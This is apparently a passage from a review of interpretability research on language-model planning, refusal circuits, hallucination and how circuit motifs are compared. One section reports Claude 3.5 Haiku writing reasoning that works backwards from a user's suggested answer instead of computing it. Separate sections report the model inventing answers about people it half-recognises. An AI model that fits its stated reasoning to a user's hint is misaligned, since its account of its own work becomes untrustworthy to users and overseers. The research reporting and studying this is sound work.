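The team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature from another poem, testing this at one token at a time. The rhyme changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppression could hardly have worked elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break. But the "green" feature could have had an effect wherever the team added it, so its failure at other tokens suggests that later steps take the plan from the line break specifically.

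The team also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is coherent but doesn't rhyme. This shows that the model can use a plan researchers supply, but not how often it makes one itself. The team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems it investigated. It suggests that the transcoder may have missed the features in the rest, or that the model may not always plan.

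### Three conditions for planning

The couplet meets three conditions that later studies turned into explicit tests:

1. **Early representation.** Before the model writes the output, its internal activity represents that output, or a property of it such as its rhyme.
2. **Effect on the output.** Changing the representation changes the later output.
3. **Effect on the words between.** Changing the representation also changes the words that lead up to the output.

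An early representation of a later token is, on its own, weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future tokens, but the task needs no planning. They also explain why an effect on the later output isn't enough. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the representation doesn't affect the choice of "is" in between, which the model would write for any capital.

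Hanna and Ameisen call an early representation's effect on the later output forward planning, and its effect on the words leading up to that output backward planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use the same terms in *What's the plan?*. Both teams count backward planning as successful only if the intermediate words change in a way that prepares for the planned output, as "like a starving" prepares for "rabbit".

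### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to a version of Gemma-2-2B further trained to follow instructions. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The team searched its sparse autoencoder features for any that promote a token the model writes later, then suppressed these features and let the model write the rest again. A feature counted as planning only if suppressing it changed the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and removed the later token altogether.

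No features passed at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only just before that word, so the team concluded that the model improvised. This result comes from a single couplet, and the autoencoders could have missed a plan, just as the transcoder might have in half of Haiku's poems.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on couplets from ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ight" and words in "-ing". They didn't use trained features. Instead, for each pair of families, they took the model's average activity at the end of lines in the second family and subtracted the average for the first. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single token, which is known as steering, pushed the model towards the second family. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steering on the last word of the first line produced the new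 rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

That result doesn't rule out improvisation, because a model that chooses a rhyme only when it needs one would also use the altered sound of the first line's last word. Evidence for planning has to come from the words between the two rhyming words.

To test whether models write a line towards a rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from each second line, hid the first line and had the model fill the gap. If the model had written the line towards a rhyme, it should choose a word from that rhyme family more often than chance, and all 23 models did. When the lines had been written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for unsteered lines. Shared subject matter could explain some of this, however. If first lines ending in "-ight" are often about the night, a second line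 on the same subject will favour "light" or "bright" even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with transcoder features in Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Starting with 985 first lines, they selected couplets that each model had rhymed successfully and traced the rhyming word. In the larger models, features for the end of a line of poetry activate partway through the second line. These features cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme.

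The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, while the largest model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. With steering on, the models were about as likely to produce it after the rewritten words as after the original ones.

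Hanna and Ameisen may disagree with Maar and colleagues partly because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, so the model could still get the rhyme from it, and their test could miss a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to small effects but also to shared subject matter. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also missed some, so their steering was probably incomplete.

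Even when models prepare a rhyme, the line break may have no special role. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the token after it. They then replaced the internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme, a method called activation patching. In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In the other 13 models it had little or no effect, and most of them still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

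These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern with steering, which had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The location seen in Haiku's graph is therefore a poor way to define rhyme planning. A probe also can't establish where a model plans its rhyme, because most of the models hold rhyme information at the line break without using it.

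### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their procedure to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one problem, the model sorts pairs by their second element, which requires the index "1" near the end of the line. A feature promoting "1" is active before the model writes a comma earlier in the line. When the team suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote "1".

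They excluded cases in which the later token was already in the prompt, because the feature might only reflect what the model had read. They also excluded cases in which suppressing the feature produced nonsense. Some features that passed promoted one relevant token and nine apparently unrelated ones, which weakens the claim that they represent a specific plan.

The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It still showed signs of planning, sometimes for the wrong token. On a formula that needed "(n+2)", it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and suppressing those for the minus sign led it to the correct formula. The team concludes that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan. The comparison favours the tuned model, though, because the team had selected only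 problems that the tuned model solved.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

The shortest plans span two words. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for accountants are already active on the word "is". These features activate others that promote the articles, and the model writes "an".

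The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. Setting the planned-noun features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the mistakes. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because "a" is the default and doesn't depend on the planned noun.

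The noun features promote the token "an" mainly through the article features in between, rather than directly as a side effect of how the model stores the word. Strengthening the noun features lost most of its benefit when all other features were frozen.

Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, so writing "an" is just starting to spell it. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which continues with "is" because the answer is 1. A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit. A Spanish task with "el" and "la" worked less well. In that task, the features represented the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

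Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart". In all 23 models, steering the model at the end of a question towards the other noun changed both the answer and the proportion of "a" and "an".

### Planning and model size

The table applies the three conditions to each study.

| Study and task | Models | Early representation | Effect on the output | Effect on the words between |
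|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, rhymes | Claude 3.5 Haiku | In about half of the poems | Yes; 70% with injected words | Yes, in examples |
| Nainani and colleagues, one couplet | Gemma-2-2B | Only just before the rhyme | Only just before the rhyme | No |
| Nainani and colleagues, code | Gemma-2-2B | In 13 of 60 problems | In the same 13 | In the same 13 |
| Maar and colleagues, rhymes | 23 models, 1B–32B | Rhyme family, on the first line's last word | Yes, weaker in some small models | Above chance in all models |
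| Maar and colleagues, answers | 23 models, 1B–32B | Answer, at the end of the question | Yes | Yes, on "a" and "an" |
| Hanna and Ameisen, "a" or "an" | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Yes, though rare in the smallest | Often, when steered | Yes, mainly for "an"; reliable choice only at 14B |
| Hanna and Ameisen, rhymes | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Rhyme sounds | Mainly at 8B and 14B | Words change but do not prepare for the rhyme |
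| Ma and Rui, rhymes | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | At the line break, clearer in larger models | From the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters up, while Hanna and Ameisen see simple planning emerge at 4 to 8 billion and succeed consistently only at 14 billion. Maar and colleagues count any measurable influence on the intervening words as planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's result depends on how often the model chooses the right word. Both teams find stronger effects in larger models, but size alone doesn't determine the mechanism, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does.

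Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to improve their predictions. Ordinary training may also do little to reward planning, because the training text always supplies the correct preceding words. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets "an" from the text when it has to predict the noun.

### Working backwards from a given answer

Lindsey and colleagues describe a related pattern in arithmetic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423), which it can't work out directly, and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that it reached this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

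Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When the suggested answer changed, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it always reached the correct result whatever the user suggested. The graph doesn't show why the model relied on the hint in the first case, because that depends on attention.

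A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, calls such reasoning a special case of planning ahead. In both the poem and the calculation, the model starts from an end point and fills in the steps that lead there.

### A shared role, different circuits

That comparison works if a motif is a sequence of roles. Hanna and Ameisen also use the word this way. They write that successful planning circuits often follow a motif in which features for a planned word activate other features that adapt the words before it. But they found no single circuit for all planning tasks, and they describe the mechanisms for articles and couplets as distinct.

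Maar and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to later tokens. In four couplets, copying only these heads' activity from steered runs reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions, and a different head seemed important there. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the results suggest that the two kinds of planning use different heads to carry the plan.

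The model may not need to carry much information forward in the article task. The noun comes only two tokens after "is", so the model could work out "accountant" once to choose the article and again to write the noun. The path from financial records to "accountant" to "an" resembles the one from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The main difference is that the model goes on to write the intermediate step, "accountant". The article graph could therefore be classed with multi-hop lookup as easily as with rhyme planning.

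The arithmetic case is less like the couplet, because the prompt supplies the target. Under Nainani and colleagues' rule, it would not count as planning, since the later token is already in the text. The model also doesn't have to retain the target, because once it has written 0.8, ordinary multiplication by 5 gives 4. In the couplet, however, the "rabbit" features directly influence both the word "like" and the rhyme itself.

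## Do hallucination, refusal and name recognition share one on-by-default circuit?

In two-step lookup and in planning, features produce an output mainly by activating other features. Lindsey and colleagues also describe a pattern that depends on suppression. In this default-and-inhibit pattern, a broad context is enough to drive a response unless other features suppress it. Their main example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people it doesn't know. The same circuit may explain some hallucinations, in which a model makes up false information, because a model that wrongly suppresses its default of declining will guess. The graphs give little support for assigning refusals of harmful requests to this circuit, though they often begin with the same words as refusals to answer questions about unknown people.

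### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Training a model to predict text rewards plausible guesses. Haiku completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. Fine-tuning, which later turns the text predictor into an assistant, discourages such guesses. When a user asked the assistant to name Michael Batkin's sport in one word, it apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

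The team traced a graph back from the first token of the apology and found two competing paths. In one, features related to sports promote naming a sport. The other runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are typically active when the assistant questions a premise or says it lacks information. On this prompt, the second path outweighs the first.

The "can't answer" features have two main inputs. The first is a group of "Assistant" features, which are active across a wide range of user-assistant exchanges, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that the "can't answer" features are on by default in any such exchange. The second is a group of "unknown name" features, which receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names. The "unknown name" features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

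To see how the model answers when it does know, the team asked the same question about Michael Jordan and traced back from the "can't answer" features instead of the output. Those features were all either inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

Two interventions support this account. Activating the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The second result is weaker because these replies only suggest uncertainty. The request for a one-word answer doesn't fully explain this, since the Batkin prompt contained the same request and the model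 still wrote an apology.

### A familiar name without a known answer

The team then asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. The model apologized and wrote that it couldn't confidently name one. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. "Assistant" features and two features for unknown names drove the "can't answer" features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt was active. When the team activated the known-answer features, the model made up an answer. The effect grew as they increased the activation.

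When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, but more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. When the team strongly inhibited these features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

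These results suggest that the model recognized Karpathy's name and suppressed its default refusal, although it couldn't recall a paper he had written. Lindsey and colleagues therefore leave open whether the circuit reflects real awareness of what the model knows. The circuit may only use a name's familiarity to estimate whether the model is likely to have an answer.

This is a detailed explanation of one hallucination. A broader test would vary familiarity and recall separately, for example by including obscure authors whose one paper the model can recall. If familiarity controls the default refusal, the model should sometimes decline to name papers it can recall.

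### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows how the parts could interact. Let k be the combined strength of the known-entity and known-answer features. The strength of the "unknown name" features, u, and of the "can't answer" features, c, are

u = max(0, 0.6 − k)

c = max(0, 1.0 + u − k)

The 1.0 is the constant input from "Assistant" features, and the 0.6 is the input that any name provides. A competing path promotes an answer with a fixed strength of 0.9. The model declines if c is larger than 0.9 and answers if c is smaller.

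| Case | k | u | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name (Batkin, Batson) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Declines |
| Known name and answer (Jordan) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Answers correctly |
| Familiar name, unknown answer (Karpathy) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | Answers wrongly |
| Karpathy, with known features inhibited | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Declines |

When k is below 0.6, increasing it weakens "can't answer" in two ways, because the known features suppress "can't answer" both directly and through "unknown name". The model switches from declining to answering at k = 0.35, well below the strength for Jordan. Weak activation of the known features can therefore be enough to produce a guess, and nothing in the equations depends on whether that guess is right.

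The worked example also helps explain an intervention that didn't work as the team expected. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt apparently wasn't enough to make the model decline. In the example, restoring u to 0.6 while k stays at 1.5 raises c only to 0.1, so the model still answers. It would decline only if u exceeded 1.4, more than twice its value for a completely unknown name. We would expect this failure if the known features also suppress "can't answer" directly.

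The strength of the successful interventions is a bigger problem. As in the Dallas experiments, Lindsey and colleagues generally had to change the features by large amounts relative to their activity on the original prompts. A strong enough push can change the output through routes the model doesn't normally use, so these experiments don't show how much the circuit contributes to an ordinary answer.

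### Is declining really the default?

A rival account explains the same four cases without a general default. Under this account, the "can't answer" features need positive evidence that something is unfamiliar, and the assistant context alone doesn't make the model decline. The names Batkin and Batson provide that evidence, unlike Jordan and Karpathy.

The accounts make different predictions for questions that contain no name, such as "What was the most common shoe size among medieval bakers?" In the worked example, u drops out when there is no name, and k is 0 if the model recognizes no answer. The assistant context still gives c = 1.0, so the model declines. In the rival account, c stays at 0 and the model guesses.

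| Prompt | Declining is the default | Declining needs evidence of unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name | Declines | Declines |
| Familiar name | Answers | Answers |
| No name, no known answer | Declines | Guesses |
| No name, easy question, known-answer features suppressed | "Can't answer" features become active | "Can't answer" features stay inactive |

The last prompt is the cleanest test because nothing in an easy question, such as how many days there are in a week, suggests that the model should decline. Any activity in the "can't answer" features after the suppression would therefore have to come from a default. With the bakers question, the activity could also come from the model recognizing the question as unanswerable from its form.

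All four published cases ask about a named person, so they don't establish whether the "can't answer" features are on by default or need an unfamiliar name to activate them. The direct edges from "Assistant" features to "can't answer" features suggest a default, but they show only that the context contributes, and it may contribute too little to matter without an unfamiliar name. The Karpathy intervention doesn't settle the question either, because inhibiting the known features also made the "unknown name" features more active.

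Counting how often the "can't answer" features are active, with and without the assistant format, could help show whether they are on by default. Lindsey and colleagues report no such count for these features, but they did one for a feature representing the odd trained habits of a model that recommended chocolate for soup. That feature was active on all 100 short questions and statements presented as a user's message to an assistant, and on only one of the same 100 texts without that format. This is good evidence that the assistant context is enough to activate the feature, although it doesn't show that anything normally suppresses it.

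### Known and unknown entities in open models

The idea that models track which names they recognize predates these graphs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied basketball players, films, cities and songs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active almost only for one group.

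The best features worked across all four types of entity. One feature for known entities responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one for unknown entities responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". This shows that recognition can be fairly general, but it doesn't show whether the unknown-entity feature is on by default. The feature would respond to the same entities whether it detected unfamiliar names or was activated by every name and suppressed for familiar ones.

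The team also changed the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, unlike the "unknown name" features in Haiku. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model decline only slightly less often, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

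Another of their experiments fits the rival account better. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, the model declined far less often. In the worked example, by contrast, removing u leaves c at 1.0, so the model would still decline. The assistant context therefore seems too weak to make Gemma 2 2B decline without a signal of unfamiliarity. It might still contribute, and removing the direction may also have removed other information encoded along it.

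Ferrando and colleagues found a second route that an attribution graph with frozen attention would not show. Some attention heads copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the entity, even when it was a known one. Unfamiliarity may therefore weaken the answer as well as promote declining to answer. In the worked example, the answer path would fall below 0.9.

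#### Tests at natural strengths

To make the model decline, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the model's whole internal state at that point. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the same features matter at the values they take on ordinary prompts.

They paired questions about unknown entities with matched questions about known ones and measured the difference in how often Gemma 2 2B declined to answer. They then copied a feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question. If the feature accounted for the whole difference, the model should decline as often as it does for unknown entities. Copying either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline more often, but only at values beyond its natural range.

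The result for the unknown-entity feature is compatible with default-and-inhibit, because copying u = 0.6 into the Jordan case leaves c at 0.1, as before. The result for the known-entity feature is harder to reconcile with it. If that one feature carried all of k, copying in its low value from an unknown-entity question should restore the default and make the model decline. Either recognition is spread over many features and this one carries only a small share, or the feature tracks familiarity but the model makes little use of it.

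Che and Li also looked beyond single features, using the average difference in a model's internal activity between known and unknown entities as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value from an unknown-entity question made the model decline much more often, but copying it from a known-entity question did little to stop the model from declining. In Gemma, copying from a known-entity question had the stronger effect. They also disrupted earlier parts of both models and then restored the direction to its normal value, which recovered little of the original behaviour in either model.

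Llama's result suggests that the direction can make the model decline, but that other signals can too. Che and Li caution that a weak result in one of these tests doesn't exclude other causal roles for a feature. Their method detected effects at natural strengths for a separate refusal direction included as a check, so it isn't simply too insensitive.

They also cite two studies from 2026 that complicate the idea of a single shared circuit. Galeone and colleagues found that detecting a made-up entity and steering a model to refuse can involve different directions. Vicentino repeated the entity work on a Qwen model and found that steering a single feature didn't make the model's confidence more accurate, while removing several features increased hallucination.

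None of these studies repeats the Haiku experiment, which used attribution graphs to trace how known-entity features suppress "can't answer" features. The 2025 review by Lindsey and colleagues reports that other groups reproduced many of the original findings in small open models, but its examples do not include the hallucination circuit.

#### Knowing a name and knowing the answer

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model declined 62.9% of the factual questions in PopQA, while a Qwen3 model declined 1.7%. If the Qwen3 model does decline by default, that default rarely determines its response.

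The researchers also trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, counting refusals as failures. For Llama on PopQA, the probe beat predictions based on the prompt text by 24.9 percentage points. Leaving out the questions Llama had declined reduced the advantage to 20.8 points, so about 83% of the original advantage came from telling right answers from wrong ones and the rest from refusals.

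Ferrando and colleagues found a similar signal in an earlier Gemma model. One feature, which was also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, predicted errors moderately well when the model did answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature was more active for the wrong one about 73% of the time.

A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when it has internal signs that the answer will be wrong. In the Karpathy case, such a signal might have been present without reaching the "can't answer" features, or the model might have had no signal beyond the familiar name. Researchers can't tell which from the graph unless they look for that signal specifically.

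### Refusals of harmful requests

Ferrando and colleagues define a knowledge refusal as declining for a reason such as missing information, rather than safety. The distinction matters because fine-tuning taught Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", which is also how it began its response about Michael Batkin. A graph traced back from "I" could end in similar output features for both kinds of refusal, even if the reasons for declining were different.

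Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model refused, although it would write an advertisement for either substance alone. To refuse, it therefore has to combine the two and represent the result as harmful.

In their graph for a direct request for instructions to make a weapon, for example, features for the weapon combine with features for the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. These activate features for dangerous requests, which combine with features for dialogue between a user and an assistant to activate general "harmful request" and refusal features. This refusal therefore depends on both the assistant context and the harmful content. If refusal were instead the default, the refusal features would be active for every request, and the model would comply only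 when something marked the request as safe.

To look for a more general structure, the team also started from a general "harmful request" feature and followed the global weights backwards to features for particular kinds of harm, and forwards to refusal features in later layers. They then traced graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were strongly connected to one another.

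These features clustered loosely by meaning, which suggests that the model does more than apply a single yes-or-no test for harm. Lindsey and colleagues highlight two categories. Features in the first respond to specific dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in computer systems, and do so mostly in ordinary text. They activate features in the second category, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually when a user addresses an assistant.

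When the team trained its auxiliary networks only on the kind of text used before fine-tuning, few refusal features appeared. The researchers suggest that models first learn about separate kinds of harm and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general "harmful request" feature. Name recognition seems to have a different history, because Ferrando and colleagues found their entity features with autoencoders trained on the base model. But the scarcity of refusal features is only weak evidence about when they form, because an auxiliary network that never sees conversations with an assistant is unlikely to learn features that are active mainly in those conversations.

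*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* provides further evidence that content drives these refusals. It uses three prompts written to be close to the border between acceptable and harmful. A chat version of Gemma-2-2B answered all three by default, but features related to each prompt's content could make it refuse. For a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, one of these features represented infectious disease.

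The 200-prompt analysis is broader than the evidence for the "can't answer" circuit, but it wasn't designed to test whether refusal is on by default. Features that suppress refusal would act on harmless requests, and all 200 prompts were harmful. The team also used global weights based on how often features are active together, and such weights tend to miss suppression. The published graphs show that harmful content drives refusal, but they provide no positive evidence that safe content suppresses it. A fair search for suppression would need matched harmless prompts.

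### What the two kinds of declining share

Refusals with different causes could still share a common step. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested this with sets of four prompts built on the same template. Each set contained a prompt the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and a matched control for each. The paper measured the average difference in internal activity between each kind of refusal and its control. It concludes that both kinds involve a shared commitment to decline, which the model then specifies differently for each.

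*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes that study further in its review of earlier work. The two average differences shared a large component, while the parts specific to each type appeared mainly in late layers. Probes trained to detect safety refusals worked better on knowledge refusals than probes trained on knowledge refusals did on safety refusals. The review also notes as a limitation that the researchers only added refusal directions to prompts the model would normally answer. This shows that the directions can cause refusal, but not that ordinary refusals depend on them.

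The paper's own results partly agree, since the directions for different kinds of abstention are partly shared. It also describes another study in which several categories of refusal had different directions, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing too much. That study attributed this pattern to a core of features shared across categories, alongside others specific to each.

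These findings don't show that the two behaviours share one default-and-inhibit circuit. A common direction shows that the model's state is similar when it is about to decline, whatever the reason, but not what produced that state. In Haiku, an unfamiliar name and a dangerous request could each activate separate features that then feed into a shared representation of declining.

| | Declining for lack of knowledge | Refusing for harm |
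|---|---|---|
| Role of the assistant context | Drives "can't answer" features directly | Combines with harmful content |
| Other main driver | Unfamiliar names | Features for harmful content and requests |
| Known suppressors | Known-entity and known-answer features | None reported in these graphs |
| Evidence from Haiku | Four questions about named people, with interventions | Individual graphs and 200 harmful prompts |
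| Possible shared parts | Apologetic opening; common refusal direction in other models | The same |

### Why graphs miss suppressed features

The default-and-inhibit motif is unusually difficult to find because attribution graphs include only active features, so a feature that the model successfully suppresses doesn't appear in them. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, a widely available tool for building these graphs, computes the direct effects of "each non-zero transcoder feature".

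In the worked example, the "can't answer" feature for Jordan receives 1.0 from the assistant context and −1.5 from the known features. The total is −0.5, so its activation is zero. A graph traced back from "Basketball" would therefore show how the model arrived at the sport but not that it also suppressed a tendency to decline. In the Karpathy case, c is 0.1, so the feature would appear at first but might be pruned.

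The Anthropic team got around this by comparing prompts. They found the "can't answer" features in the Batkin graph, and could then add them to the Jordan graph as targets and trace back to the features suppressing them. This requires a suitable pair of prompts. Without one, researchers would have to choose from tens of millions of inactive features, almost all of which are inactive simply because nothing in the prompt relates to them.

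One possible solution is to switch off active features one at a time and record which inactive features become active. On the Jordan prompt, suppressing a strong known-entity feature might activate the "can't answer" feature. But if several features can each suppress it on their own, switching off any one of them will change nothing, and the search will miss the default.

The same problem affects explanations of why a model failed to refuse. When Haiku began to comply in the harmful exchange and then broke off, the graphs couldn't show why the refusal features had stayed largely inactive at first. The team had to look for those features separately and compare how active they were in this exchange and on a direct request that the model had refused.

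## When do two subgraphs count as the same motif?

Declining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety can involve similar internal states without sharing a circuit, so researchers who compare them have to decide what counts as a match. The same decision affects every claim that a motif recurs. Five criteria are available, listed here roughly from strict to loose:

1. Same features: both subgraphs contain the same features with the same connections.
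2. Same behaviour: the features may differ, but across many prompts they respond to the same kinds of text and affect the output in the same way.
3. Same roles in the same order: each node has a counterpart that does the corresponding job, and the connections between counterparts match.
4. Same response to interventions: changing a node has the same kind of effect as changing its counterpart.
5. Same algorithm: one abstract procedure describes both subgraphs.

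The order is only rough. For example, two subgraphs can match in roles and wiring but still respond differently when a researcher switches off a node.

### Overlap between the Dallas and Oakland graphs

Lindsey and colleagues call their Dallas and Oakland graphs analogous. Suppose each graph has just six supernodes. The Dallas graph has "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Oakland graph has "Oakland", "state", "California", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Sacramento".

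The usual measure of shared parts is Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union. It is the number of items found in both sets divided by the number found in either. The two graphs have nine distinct supernodes between them and share three, so their overlap is 3/9, or 0.33.

The edges overlap even less. Suppose each graph has five edges, not counting the shortcut. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" and "state" feed "Texas", "capital" feeds "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". Only the edge from "capital" to "say a capital" appears in both graphs, so the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11.

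The graphs are therefore mostly different by the strictest criterion. But their wiring and roles match exactly, and replacing the Texas features with California features in the Dallas prompt makes the model output "Sacramento". Overlap measures only how many of the same parts the model used.

High overlap can also mislead, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still lack the few nodes or connections that make it work. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared automatically found circuits with ones that researchers had worked out by hand. On a task that involved completing a sentence about two people with the right name, the smallest automatic circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's nodes recovered none of the full model's performance (a faithfulness of 0%). On the greater-than task, the equivalent circuit's faithfulness was only 51%.

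Low overlap may also reflect the search method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines "circuit non-uniqueness" as having two distinct circuits that each preserve nearly all of a model's performance on the same task. The non-uniqueness is strong if the two circuits share few edges. In that case, a method could pick one circuit for the first prompt and the other for the second, even if the model processes both prompts the same way.

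### One concept spread over several features

Counting only exact feature matches lowers overlap further because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder represents one concept with several narrow features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite earlier work in which a broad feature split into several finer ones as the auxiliary network grew.

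Suppose a transcoder has four Texas features, for the state's cities, laws, sports teams and place in lists of states. One prompt activates the first two, and another activates the last three. The two prompts share one of the four features, an overlap of 0.25. A smaller transcoder with a single Texas feature would give an overlap of 1. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference in overlap comes entirely from the choice of transcoder.

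Pruning can lower the figure further. In the prompts about the opposite of "small", it cut the proportion of multilingual features shared by all three languages from 74% to 37%, although the model's activity had not changed.

Two prompts therefore usually share more of their mechanism than their overlap in exact features suggests. They can also share less, since one feature may play different roles on different prompts.

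Grouping features into supernodes undoes some of the splitting, because all four Texas features would go into the same supernode. But the result then depends on the annotator. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, their supernodes contained an average of 4.9 features. When Patel and colleagues gave their language model every feature in the same graphs, its supernodes contained an average of 26.4. The average number of supernodes per graph rose only from 6.6 to 8.3. Two diagrams can therefore look alike even though the supernodes in one contain about five times as many features.

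### Matching features by what they do

Instead of comparing features by identity, researchers can compare their behaviour. Probe prompting, Birardi and Paulo's method, does this by running each feature in a graph on several extra prompts:

1. A language model identifies the main concepts in the original prompt and writes a few probe prompts about them, typically four or five, in a similar grammatical form.
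2. The researchers record which token activates each feature most on each probe, and how concentrated its activity is.
3. Fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles. It can detect a particular word, detect a family of related words, represent a relation through diffuse activity, or promote a coming word ("say X").
4. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

One feature in the Dallas graph shows why a single prompt isn't enough to label a feature. It was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. Across the probes, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", and its highest activation came just before "capital". The method therefore labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

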